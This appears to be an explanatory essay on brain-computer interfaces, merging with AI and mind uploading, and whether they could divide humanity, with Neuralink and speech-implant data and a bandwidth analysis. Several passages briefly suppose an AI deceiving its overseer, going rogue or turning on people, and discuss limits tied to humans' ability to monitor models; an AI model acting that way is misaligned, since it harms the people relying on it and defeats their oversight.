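# Brain-computer interfaces, merging with AI and mind uploading as causes of a split in humanity

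## What would it mean for humanity to divide by technology instead of genes?

Humanity could divide by technology if some people joined their brains to artificial intelligence or moved their minds onto computers, and others did not. The more familiar worry is a genetic split, in which parents who can afford it choose or edit their children's genes, those children do the same, and the two groups of descendants drift far apart over many generations. A technological split would not have to wait for a new generation, because adults could, at least in principle, make these changes to themselves.

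People who expect one of these changes often expect the other too. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, written while he was working on OpenAI, Sam Altman predicted that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He added that most Silicon Valley guesses for when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075.

### From a headband to a mind without a brain

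A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Specialists disagree about exactly what the term covers. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment for the US Congress, includes only devices that measure brain signals, decode what the user intends and control a machine accordingly. Wolpaw's *Brain-computer interfaces* also requires the system to measure brain activity and turn it into an artificial output, which may restore or enhance what nerves and muscles normally do. Neither definition includes devices that only stimulate the brain. The broader definition is more useful for discussing a division of humanity, because a device that only sends commands out of the brain could add only so much to a mind.

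Some BCIs sit on the head like a tight cap. Surgeons place others in the brain or on its surface, and one type goes in through a vein in the neck. In 2025, Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that Bradford Smith could type using only brain signals. Smith has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The device is still experimental. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported in November 2026 that the company had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission to start a pivotal trial, the late stage whose results can support an application to sell the device.

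Smith's implant restores something his disease took from him. UNESCO's brochure on its neurotechnology recommendation separates such medical uses from human enhancement, which raises mental or physical capacities beyond what therapy requires. It is enhancement that could divide humanity, so a patient with a medical implant still belongs with the unmodified humans, meaning people with no enhancement interface, uploaded mind or engineered genome. The line between therapy and enhancement is a little blurry. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that a paralysed person who steers a computer by thought has regained an ordinary ability by gaining one that healthy people lack.

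Merging means joining a living human brain to AI so closely that the two work as one system. Nobody has done this, but a lawyer with a two-way implant might half-form a question about an old case and have an AI model's answer come to her much as a memory would, without her reading or hearing anything. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced funding for a laboratory, co-founded by Altman in a personal capacity, whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

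People also use "merge" much more loosely. Altman thought the merge had already begun, with phones controlling what people do and feeds determining their moods, and said it might take the form of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The extended mind thesis offers some philosophical support for this usage. It holds that an outside object can become part of a person's mind if she has it reliably to hand, habitually uses it, can easily get information from it, and accepts that information more or less automatically. Someone who always follows the advice of the assistant on her phone would seem to qualify. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial, and contrast it with the ordinary view that a calculator multiplies for its user without changing her own ability at arithmetic. Whichever view of the mind is right, the loose sense is of little help in describing a division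 of humanity. If using a phone counts as merging, a large part of the world has already merged, and the word no longer identifies a group that others could fall behind.

Uploading, which goes furthest, means making a whole brain emulation of a particular person that is meant to carry on that person's mind. The mind that then runs on the computer is called an upload. An emulation has to reproduce the internal causal workings of the brain as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain. A true emulation would retrieve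 the memory or report that there was none.

This example is also imaginary. A woman dies, and technicians fix her brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under an electron microscope, and trace the neurons and their connections across the images. They combine this map with measurements of how living neurons behave and run the result as a model, with cameras and microphones as its senses. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this destructive uploading and describes two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them one by one until no biological neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it intact, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do this.

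If someone did manage it, the result would be two beings, whom Chalmers names BioDave and DigiDave. Philosophers disagree about whether DigiDave would be conscious and whether he would be Dave. Chalmers leans towards yes on consciousness and has no settled view on identity. Either way, BioDave's brain would be unchanged, so the procedure would add one upload without removing anyone from the biological population.

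These technologies lie on a single scale. At one end is a headband, which its wearer can take off at night. Next is an implant, which needs a surgeon to remove it and carries risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage when it is put in. Further along are two-way implants tied closely to an AI, then brains in which artificial parts have replaced some of the neurons, and at the far end a mind that runs on a computer with no brain. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, distinguishes approaches that add to the brain from approaches that replace parts of it, which is probably the most important distinction on the scale. Removing an addition leaves the original brain in place, though it may be scarred or out of practice, while removing a replacement leaves a gap where the original part used to be.

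### What "splitting" can mean

The mildest kind of split is an inequality of abilities. People with a good interface might learn faster or do better work than people without one, while both still live in the same communities and families. Erler and Müller treat this as an extension of the existing digital divide. They observe that equal access would not fully close it, because some people's brain signals are harder to read than others', so two people with the same device may get quite different benefits.

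Inequality need not split people into separate social groups. Two groups with very unequal abilities could stay thoroughly mixed, as sighted and blind people do. A social split happens when people on each side mostly work with, befriend and marry their own kind, and come to have their own schools, laws or loyalties. Religious communities have separated in this way for centuries without any difference in ability.

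Altman wrote of "two different species" that both want to dominate the planet and so come into conflict, and he favoured a merge because it might put everyone on one team. His argument is about rivalry and would apply equally to two nations. Biologists use the word more strictly, though they do not share a single definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty. The most common is the biological species concept, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr introduced. Under it, animals or plants belong to one species if they can breed with one another and have fertile young, and if they do not breed in this way with outsiders.

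Merging with AI cannot by itself split humanity into two species in Mayr's sense. A woman with a brain-computer interface and a man without one can have healthy, fertile children, so they belong to the same species, however much their intelligence differs.

Uploads are harder to classify because the definition of a species by interbreeding does not apply to them. An upload cannot breed with a human, but it cannot breed with another upload either. Uploads have no eggs or sperm and would multiply, if at all, by copying. Their inability to breed with humans therefore does not make them a second species. Biologists face the same problem with living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a definition by interbreeding excludes everything that reproduces asexually, which covers most organisms on Earth. DRZE's *Species*, an overview from a German reference centre for bioethics,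 lists clones and hybrids among the cases in which the test is hard to carry out.

Other definitions can handle asexual life, but they disagree about uploads. The ecological species concept groups organisms by the niche they occupy. Uploads would live on electricity and processors instead of food and air, so under this concept they look very much like a separate species. The phylogenetic concept requires a unique shared ancestry. Uploads made from a thousand different people would share no ancestor that the rest of humanity lacks, but a thousand copies of one upload would, so the copies might count as a lineage of their own even though uploads in general do not. Biologists devised none of these definitions with computers in mind, and it would be a mistake to rely much on any of them. The word "species" in this debate mostly conveys that the groups would be very far apart and unlikely to come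 back together, and one can ask about both directly.

### The genetic yardstick

Genetic divergence is a growing difference between human groups that comes from selecting or editing the genes of children. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, tests their DNA, and lets the parents choose which one to implant. Editing alters the DNA itself. Both happen before birth, so the child has no say, and the effect on abilities appears only as the child grows up. A baby born in 2027 with genes that favour intelligence would start a first job in the second half of the 2040s. People already alive can benefit only through their children.

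Genetic modification is slow, but its effects can last because descendants inherit the altered genes without anyone paying again. However, each child gets half of its genes from each parent, so when a modified person has children with an unmodified one, the difference between the families shrinks. For the gap to widen over the generations, the modified families would have to keep selecting or editing genes, and probably keep marrying one another.

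Devices reverse most of this. An adult can choose one for herself and feel the effect as soon as she has learned to use it. She can replace it with a better model in ten years, whereas a person whose genes were edited before birth keeps the edits that were possible then. But her children will not inherit the device. The philosopher David Hull argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that natural selection can make a trait steadily more common only if parents pass it on to their offspring. A division based on devices therefore has to start afresh with every generation, although rich parents can buy devices for their children. Uploads fit neither pattern, because a copy of an upload would begin with everything the original had, including memories, which is more than any genome carries.

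### Speed, reversibility and sharpness

Technological divergence, the growing difference that would come from interfaces, merging or uploading, can be compared with the genetic kind on three measures.

Speed means both how soon a gap opens and how many people it covers. If a dozen billionaires got working memory implants next year, a gap would open very soon, but humanity would hardly have divided.

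Reversibility differs for a person, a family line and a population. Somebody with edited genes cannot reverse the edits, but her great-grandchildren may be close to the average if her descendants marry widely. An implant, by contrast, can be removed, and the person's children start without one regardless. Removal is not always a choice, as experts told GAO that some people in clinical trials had lost their implants because no money or medical support was available once the trial ended. A whole population may be unable to go back even if each member is free to, since a worker can hardly give up her interface alone if every employer expects one.

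The sharpness of a split depends on how much the groups differ and how few people fall between them. Groups can differ greatly and still have many intermediates, as in ring species, whose populations form a geographical ring. Neighbouring populations can interbreed but distant ones cannot, and there is no clear boundary anywhere in the ring. Human groups might be arranged like that if gradual uploading came first, because many people would then have brains that were part neuron and part circuit, as Chalmers imagines. If the only route were to scan a whole brain after death, nobody would be in between.

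## Why do some people want to merge with AI, and would it let humans keep up?

Most people who want to merge with AI fear that it will become far more capable than any person, and that people will then have little say in what happens to them. Elon Musk told the blogger Tim Urban in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017) that he had chosen brain implants over genetic enhancement because genetics was "just too slow". Musk said that a child takes twenty years to grow up and that humanity did not have that long.

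### The proposals

Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a machine in a given time. A person using a phone sends information slowly, by typing with two thumbs. Musk reasoned that a very advanced AI would not wait for such slow instructions and would act alone. He also thought that the more separate the AI was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he argued, the AI would become part of the person, as a third layer of the mind on top of the limbic system, which produces feelings like hunger and fear, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" without attributing the hunger to her limbic system, and Musk expected that she would likewise treat an idea from her AI as her own. Urban was sympathetic but admitted that he could never hold on to this thought for long.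 One night he understood how the AI could be him, but the next day he again thought of it as something he would talk to.

Musk thought that without a merge, people might end up like house cats, and that this would be a good outcome. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into small patches of habitat, and that AI could do the same to humans. He also said that symbiosis with AI would spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large companies did not hold all of it in digital form. He has since repeated his case for merging. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes him in 2024 saying that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. In June 2026, according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026), he spoke of Neuralink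 one day giving people "superhuman cybernetic abilities".

Sam Altman's reasons were more political than technical. In 2017 he warned of a conflict between two species and guessed that without a successful merge, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He sounded calmer by 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the merge would happen slowly and that true high-bandwidth interfaces might arrive around 2035. He expected many people to keep living much as before, while some would probably decide to "plug in". The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, citing the Financial Times, put the value of his laboratory, Merge Labs, at $850 million before it had fully launched.

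The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted something like a merge for decades. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expected that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain would connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud, in effect giving people more cortex. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to deliver magnetically controlled nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Kurzweil called devices like smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Subsense is a long way from removing that barrier. It was experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the launch was a non-working mock-up.

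Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued for a gentler version in *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thought devices outside the skull, or even a better user interface, might be enough. His model was writing, which changed how people think by letting them look at their own thoughts. He expected everyone to soon command the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand, and he considered augmenting the brain "likely the only way" to cope with their output. He wrote that nobody knows whether such devices would let humans keep pace, but that humans may well lose their primacy if they do not try.

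Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cared most about who makes the decisions. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he suggested that closely linking brains and computers could keep human feedback in every step of a decision, giving people less reason to hand high-level planning to an AI. Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur, has proposed going much further. People would start with ordinary interfaces and add more and more artificial thinking, until their biological brains contributed so little that they could lose them and carry on in silicon.

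The researcher Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she imagines putting on a headband one morning in 2027 and glancing at graphs that an AI agent made overnight. The labels confuse her, the headband detects her confusion, and the agent relabels the graphs without her typing. For 2035, she imagines an AI that feels like another limb. She calls this a "human-in-the-loop" future, in which AI empowers people and does not replace them.

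### Competing, keeping control and avoiding a fight

"Keeping up" can mean staying competitive with AI, keeping control of it, or avoiding a conflict between AI and people. Proponents often treat these as a single aim, but merging could achieve one without achieving the others.

A merged person stays competitive if she and her AI together do at least as well as the best AI working alone. If they do worse, companies and armies have a reason to leave her out. Ball's worry about primacy and McConaghy's plan are both largely about staying competitive in this sense.

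Controlling powerful AI means deciding what it does, which does not require matching its ability. The shareholders of an aircraft maker can dismiss its management without being able to design a wing. Merging with AI might make a person highly competitive but weaken her control. If Musk is right that she would experience the AI's ideas as her own, she could not tell which ideas came from it, as she could if she read its advice on a screen. She would then have no separate opinion to check those ideas against, so she would find it hard to notice if they were leading her somewhere she did not want to go.

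It also matters which people have control, since rule by one dictator who had merged with AI would still be human control. Musk told Urban that he feared a small group monopolising AI as well as an AI going rogue. His remedy was for billions of people to merge with AI and make decisions together.

Avoiding conflict is the aim that Musk and Altman state most vividly, but their argument that merging would achieve it is their weakest. Musk assumes that an AI in close communication with a person will come to share her interests. But bandwidth only carries information, and two people can understand each other and still want the same house. His best support is the comparison with the brain. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of its activity goes towards satisfying limbic drives, so an intelligent part can serve a simpler one. However, the two evolved together in one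 body, and neither can outlive the other. An AI in a data centre could serve a million other people alongside its user and keep running after she died.

Whether such an AI cared about its user would depend on how its makers had trained it. This is the ordinary problem of alignment, and connecting the AI to a brain does not obviously make it easier. Altman may have come to a similar view. The plan at the end of *The Gentle Singularity* is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and it does not include merging.

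### The cyborg horse

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T car went on sale. They argue that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but that nobody would manage it before there were racing cars, or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start.

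One argument that merging would not let humans keep up is that powerful AI would arrive first. Engineers can redesign every part of an AI, whereas anyone improving a brain has to work with an organ that nobody designed and that few people want operated on. Yudkowsky and Soares add that scientists do not know the "data format" in which brains store beliefs and skills, so they cannot load new ones. If researchers did begin to decode it, their partial results might help AI developers before they helped any patient. Even a person whose interface let her download experiences and run ten computers at once would be far behind an AI that did the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

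The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). He doubted that implants would give healthy people much that devices outside the body could not provide more safely. He argued that sending more data into a brain would not make it think much faster unless someone also upgraded the parts that interpret the data, which make up most of the brain. An artificial substitute for most of the brain would already be an AI of roughly human level, so there would be little reason to implant it.

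Events since 2017 mostly fit this order. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence too far before they could merge with it, and he guessed that people without disabilities could use Neuralink's technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. In late 2026 Neuralink's implant is still an experimental device for patients, and the heads of OpenAI are publicly discussing how to limit superintelligence.

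Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should pursue enhancement because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they don't consider it a substitute for halting AI research.

The comparison with horses and the Model T has a gap. A horse could not use a Model T, but merging is meant to let a person use the AI, much as a driver uses a car and moves at its speed. So even if an improved brain would lose to an AI, a brain joined to that AI might not. Showing that it would lose requires examining how the brain and the AI work together once they are joined.

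### How much the human slows the pair

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up nearly all of the time. This rule, now known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a person working with an AI.

Suppose a lawyer working alone needs ten hours to write a brief. She spends nine of them on research and drafting, which an AI could do, and one on decisions she insists on making herself, such as what her client would be willing to concede. If the AI works a thousand times faster than she does, it finishes its part in about 32 seconds, but she still needs her hour. Together they are 9.9 times faster than she was alone, and even an infinitely fast AI would only make them ten times faster. A rival firm that lets the same AI make all the decisions finishes its brief in 36 seconds, about a hundred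 times faster than the lawyer and her AI.

In general, let *h* be the share of the task that must pass through the human at human speed, and let the AI do the rest *k* times faster than she would. The pair is then faster than the human alone by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*h* and never exceeds it.

| Speed of the AI compared with the human | Speed of the pair if the human keeps a tenth of the task | Speed of the pair if she keeps a thousandth |
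|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 500 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Proponents can reply that a human needs to do far less than a tenth of the task, because she may need to steer only rarely. The head of a large company does a tiny fraction of its work and still directs it, and Ball expects everybody to be in that position. The last column of the table shows how much this helps. But a lawyer who keeps only a thousandth of the task spends 36 seconds on a case that once took her ten hours. She could stop the AI from doing something plainly mad, but she could hardly catch a subtle error or a deliberate deception. She would have to trust the AI, much as a chief executive trusts her managers, and if it deserved that trust, there would be much less reason to merge with it.

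The case for an implant is also weaker when a person rarely steers the AI, since 36 seconds is long enough to read a short summary on a screen and press a button. Buterin's proposal, with human feedback at every step, would use an interface far more, but it would also slow the pair down by giving the human a large share of the task. An interface helps most with work in between, where a person has to guide the AI often and spends more time expressing her decisions than reaching them. How much work is like that depends partly on how fast people can think, which an interface may not change.

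Bashkansky's imagined morning, in which the AI never stops to wait for her, suggests a better reply. Amdahl's calculation assumes that work stops while the human decides. If the agent keeps working and adjusts as her reactions come in, most of the delay disappears. This would work well for graphs and code, which an agent can easily redo, but much less well for a bank transfer or a missile launch, where a correction that comes a minute late may be useless.

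The quality of work also matters, not just its speed. Ball points out that people know a great deal that they have never written down, perhaps without being aware of it, and that AI systems may need this tacit knowledge. A slow human-AI pair could then beat a fast AI by doing better work. This advantage might not last, because an AI that could read the knowledge out of an expert's brain might be able to use it afterwards without her.

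McConaghy's plan aims to remove the bottleneck by running the human part of the pair on silicon too, so that it would not have to work at the speed of neurons. But the pair would then no longer include a living brain. The result would be closer to an upload, or to an AI that began as somebody's assistant, and people would disagree about which.

Merging seems unlikely to let a living person keep up with AI at tasks where speed matters and no human is required. It is more likely to help where laws, customers or colleagues require a human to make the decision, because AI isn't allowed to do that work alone.

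### One team or two

A merged person who cannot match AI may still leave other people far behind. Suppose two lawyers each need ten hours to write a brief without AI, including an hour of making decisions, and one has an interface that cuts that hour in half. Without AI, she finishes in nine and a half hours instead of ten. If both use an AI that does the other nine hours of work a thousand times faster than a person, she needs about half an hour per brief and her colleague needs about an hour, so she can write about twice as many. As AI gets faster, human decisions take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding them up matters more. If clients still want a person to decide, and an interface could save her that half hour, progress in AI would widen the gap between merged and unmodified people even if the interfaces themselves stopped improving.

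Altman's 2017 argument for a single team needs nearly everyone to merge, because anyone who doesn't is left outside it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* criticises the habit of describing the technological future as inevitable and universal, and treats Altman's essay as the leading example. Altman himself now seems to expect only some people to plug in, which undermines the hope for a single team. Musk promised the AI extension to "everyone who wants" one, which also leaves out anyone who does not. Ball hopes that people will be free to refuse, but is unsure that they will be.

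Musk thinks that an AI becomes "other" when communication with it is too slow, and that a being so much cleverer than people might then act against their interests. But merged people who thought together at high speed would also find conversation with unmodified people slow. If slow communication is enough to make an AI dangerous to humans, it would presumably also make merged humans dangerous to unmodified ones.

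A partial merge need not produce two hostile groups, because merged people would begin with human feelings and unmodified parents, spouses and friends. Adults talk slowly to small children without becoming their enemies. A conflict would probably need something to fight over, such as jobs, votes or the control of AI systems, and it would be more likely if merged people already lived and worked apart from everyone else. Even without hostility, a partial merge would create a new division between people, although the proposal was meant to prevent a division.

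Altman has recently proposed limiting AI instead of speeding people up. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that did not. Ball had warned in 2024 that hard limits on AI would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale.

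If such limits held, merging would look much more useful, because people would be trying to keep up with AI that advanced slowly or not at all. Bashkansky similarly writes that how superhuman 2035 looks depends on how superhuman society decides to make its AIs. But Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow, so the effect depends heavily on whose abilities count. If regulators asked whether merged engineers could still monitor the models, they might let AI advance beyond anything an unmodified person could follow. Judging the limits by what unmodified people could monitor would keep those people protected, and merging would not loosen the limits.

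## How much would a brain interface add to what a person with a screen can do?

A brain interface can give a paralysed person a voice or the use of a computer, but in late 2026 it would add very little for a healthy person with a screen. She can already talk to an AI faster than the best implants have let anyone communicate. Better hardware might not help much, because the person may be the slowest part of the system.

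### From a firing neuron to a word

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. A surgeon can place electrodes, tiny electrical contacts, in the outer layer of the brain, where each picks up the spikes of the few neurons nearest to it. Most implants go into the motor cortex, the area that sends commands for movement. This area often keeps working after paralysis. When a woman with a damaged spinal cord tries to move her hand, the neurons there still fire, although the commands never reach her muscles.

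A program called a decoder turns this firing into the movement of a cursor. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when she tries to move her hand right and 10 times when she tries to move it left, and another neuron does the same for up and down. The decoder counts the spikes in each fraction of a second. If the first neuron is firing fast and the second at a middling rate, the cursor goes right. Real neurons are much less tidy, so decoders combine signals from dozens or hundreds of electrodes and give more weight to the informative ones. The software finds the weights by comparing her brain activity with the path of a target that she imagines following around the screen. A separate decoder can detect an imagined squeeze of the hand and treat it as a click.

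Decoding speech takes more steps. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the University of California, Davis, for a man with ALS. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely he is to be attempting each of the phonemes, the basic sounds of English. A language model then finds the most probable sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. If the network gives "p" and "b" similar probabilities, the language model can choose "bill" over "pill" because the words before it were "please pay the". The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them out.

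Text leaves out tone and pitch. Researchers at Davis announced in November 2026 that they had translated a man's brain signals directly into an intelligible voice, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). A 58-year-old woman with ALS, a trained singer, used the technology to sing a musical scale.

These systems decode attempts to speak, which is far from reading thoughts in general. A Stanford group has gone a little further. *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the group detected inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, in patients with speech impairments.

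### How fast the best implants are

The man in the Davis study is Casey Harrell, an environmental advocate who has gone back to full-time work. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and averaged 56 words per minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right.

Harrell did not achieve those two numbers together. When he tried to speak aloud in tests, Card and colleagues measured accuracy above 99% at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring and came to prefer at home, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy. In daily life, he judged 53% of his sentences exactly right at first, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct.

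This is still a remarkable result for a man who could hardly make himself understood, but it comes from a single patient, and nobody yet knows whether it will carry over to others (The Next Web, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, 2026). Wires run through Harrell's skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set everything up.

Some other implants have been faster than Harrell's and some slower. According to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, two earlier speech implants reached 62 and 78 words per minute, though the faster one had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two paralysed people who used implants by trying to move their fingers as if typing. The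 faster of the two reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words.

Neuralink is best known for cursor control, which researchers measure in bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one square from a grid of 1,024 takes ten such choices, so a person who hits the right square once a second conveys about 10 bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three patients using older implants reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second in a Stanford study in 2017. Harrell, whose electrodes are in a speech area, reached 2.9 with his cursor.

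Neuralink's participants have done better. According to company figures relayed by the fan site Tesla North in *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants have exceeded that range. The figures also include typing at 40 words per minute with imagined finger movements. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by enthusiasts, listed personal records for six participants in January 2026, from 4.9 to 10.4 bits per second. The best users on their best runs were therefore about as fast as a typical person using a mouse, and some of the others were roughly half as fast.

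In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink's pivotal trial, called LINK. The company describes it as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, and people with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that the announcement did not give the trial's number of participants or its length. The count of more than 30 participants so far also comes from the company.

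A rival company, Paradromics, claims a far higher speed in *Think Fast*: more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. It says this is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink and academic groups have shown in clinical trials. The company's researchers Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) also estimate, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, that electrodes on the brain's surface manage about 10 bits per second and devices inside blood vessels about 1.

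The figure of 200 bits per second comes from an experiment on sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, the area of the brain that processes sound. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and used a decoder to estimate from their brain activity which tones had been playing. They then calculated how much information the decoder's output contained about the actual sequence. To demonstrate this with text, they gave each letter a code of five tones, played the codes to a sheep and recovered the letters from its brain activity.

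The test shows that the implant can carry a lot of information out of a brain. But all of that information came from a loudspeaker, and the sheep did not have to decide anything. A person sending an email has to produce the message herself, so the comparison with Neuralink is between a device's capacity and a person's performance using one. Paradromics has since begun work with people, and in September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had spoken in her own words through the implant during a phone call with her grandchildren (Paradromics, 2026).

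### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second, however fast information reaches them. If they are right, people could not think fast enough to make full use of an implant that carried 200 bits per second, so it would not be the great improvement on a keyboard that its speed suggests.

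Their simplest example is a very good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word and one bit to a character:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of ordinary English text conveys about one bit on average, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. The figure is lower because the preceding text often makes the next letter predictable. After "thank you very muc", almost any reader knows that "h" comes next, so it adds almost no information. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

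The same calculation can be used to compare typing, speech and implants. The figure for average typing below comes from a Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers, which Zimmer (2024) describes in the New York Times. The speeds for smartphones and conversation come from the review of implants.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing (faster of two people) | 22 | 1.8 |
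| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements (company figure) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typing on a keyboard | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Harrell at home) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Very good typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

Typing speed may only reflect how fast fingers can move, so Zheng and Meister also consider blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, while hardly needing to move. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that the rates of perception and movement seem to match, which would be odd if muscles were what limited the rate.

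The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The activities in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of ones and zeros, to 50, for recognising objects at a glance. Reading comes in at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. Some of this spread depends on what researchers count. According to *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human language with animal communication, speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured in sounds but only about 13 when measured in words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a paper on the place of language in AI models that also handle data such as images, calls the figure of 10 contested but still puts the step-by-step part of human thinking at tens of bits per second. Even 50 is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the light-sensitive cone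 cells of one eye.

They predict that if Elon Musk connected his brain to a computer with a Neuralink implant, he would communicate with it at about 10 bits per second, so "Musk could just use a telephone" instead. They think he has fallen for an illusion. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as if she were having all of them, faster than she can say them, but she has them one at a time.

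Neuralink's cursor records fit this prediction rather well. In 2024 Musk expected his implants to beat the existing record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. The best result on ElonX's list in early 2026 was 10.4 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister's table gives 10 to 12 for the best human performance in laboratory movement tasks. Results from a handful of participants cannot prove that the limit lies in the person rather than the implant, and better electrodes may raise the record somewhat. But the early improvement from 1 or 2 bits per second to 10 is little evidence of whether 100 is possible.

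### Does the limit apply to implants?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The omission matters for designing a robotic leg, which has to make many small corrections that its wearer never thinks about, but much less for consulting an AI, because people ask questions and judge the answers consciously.

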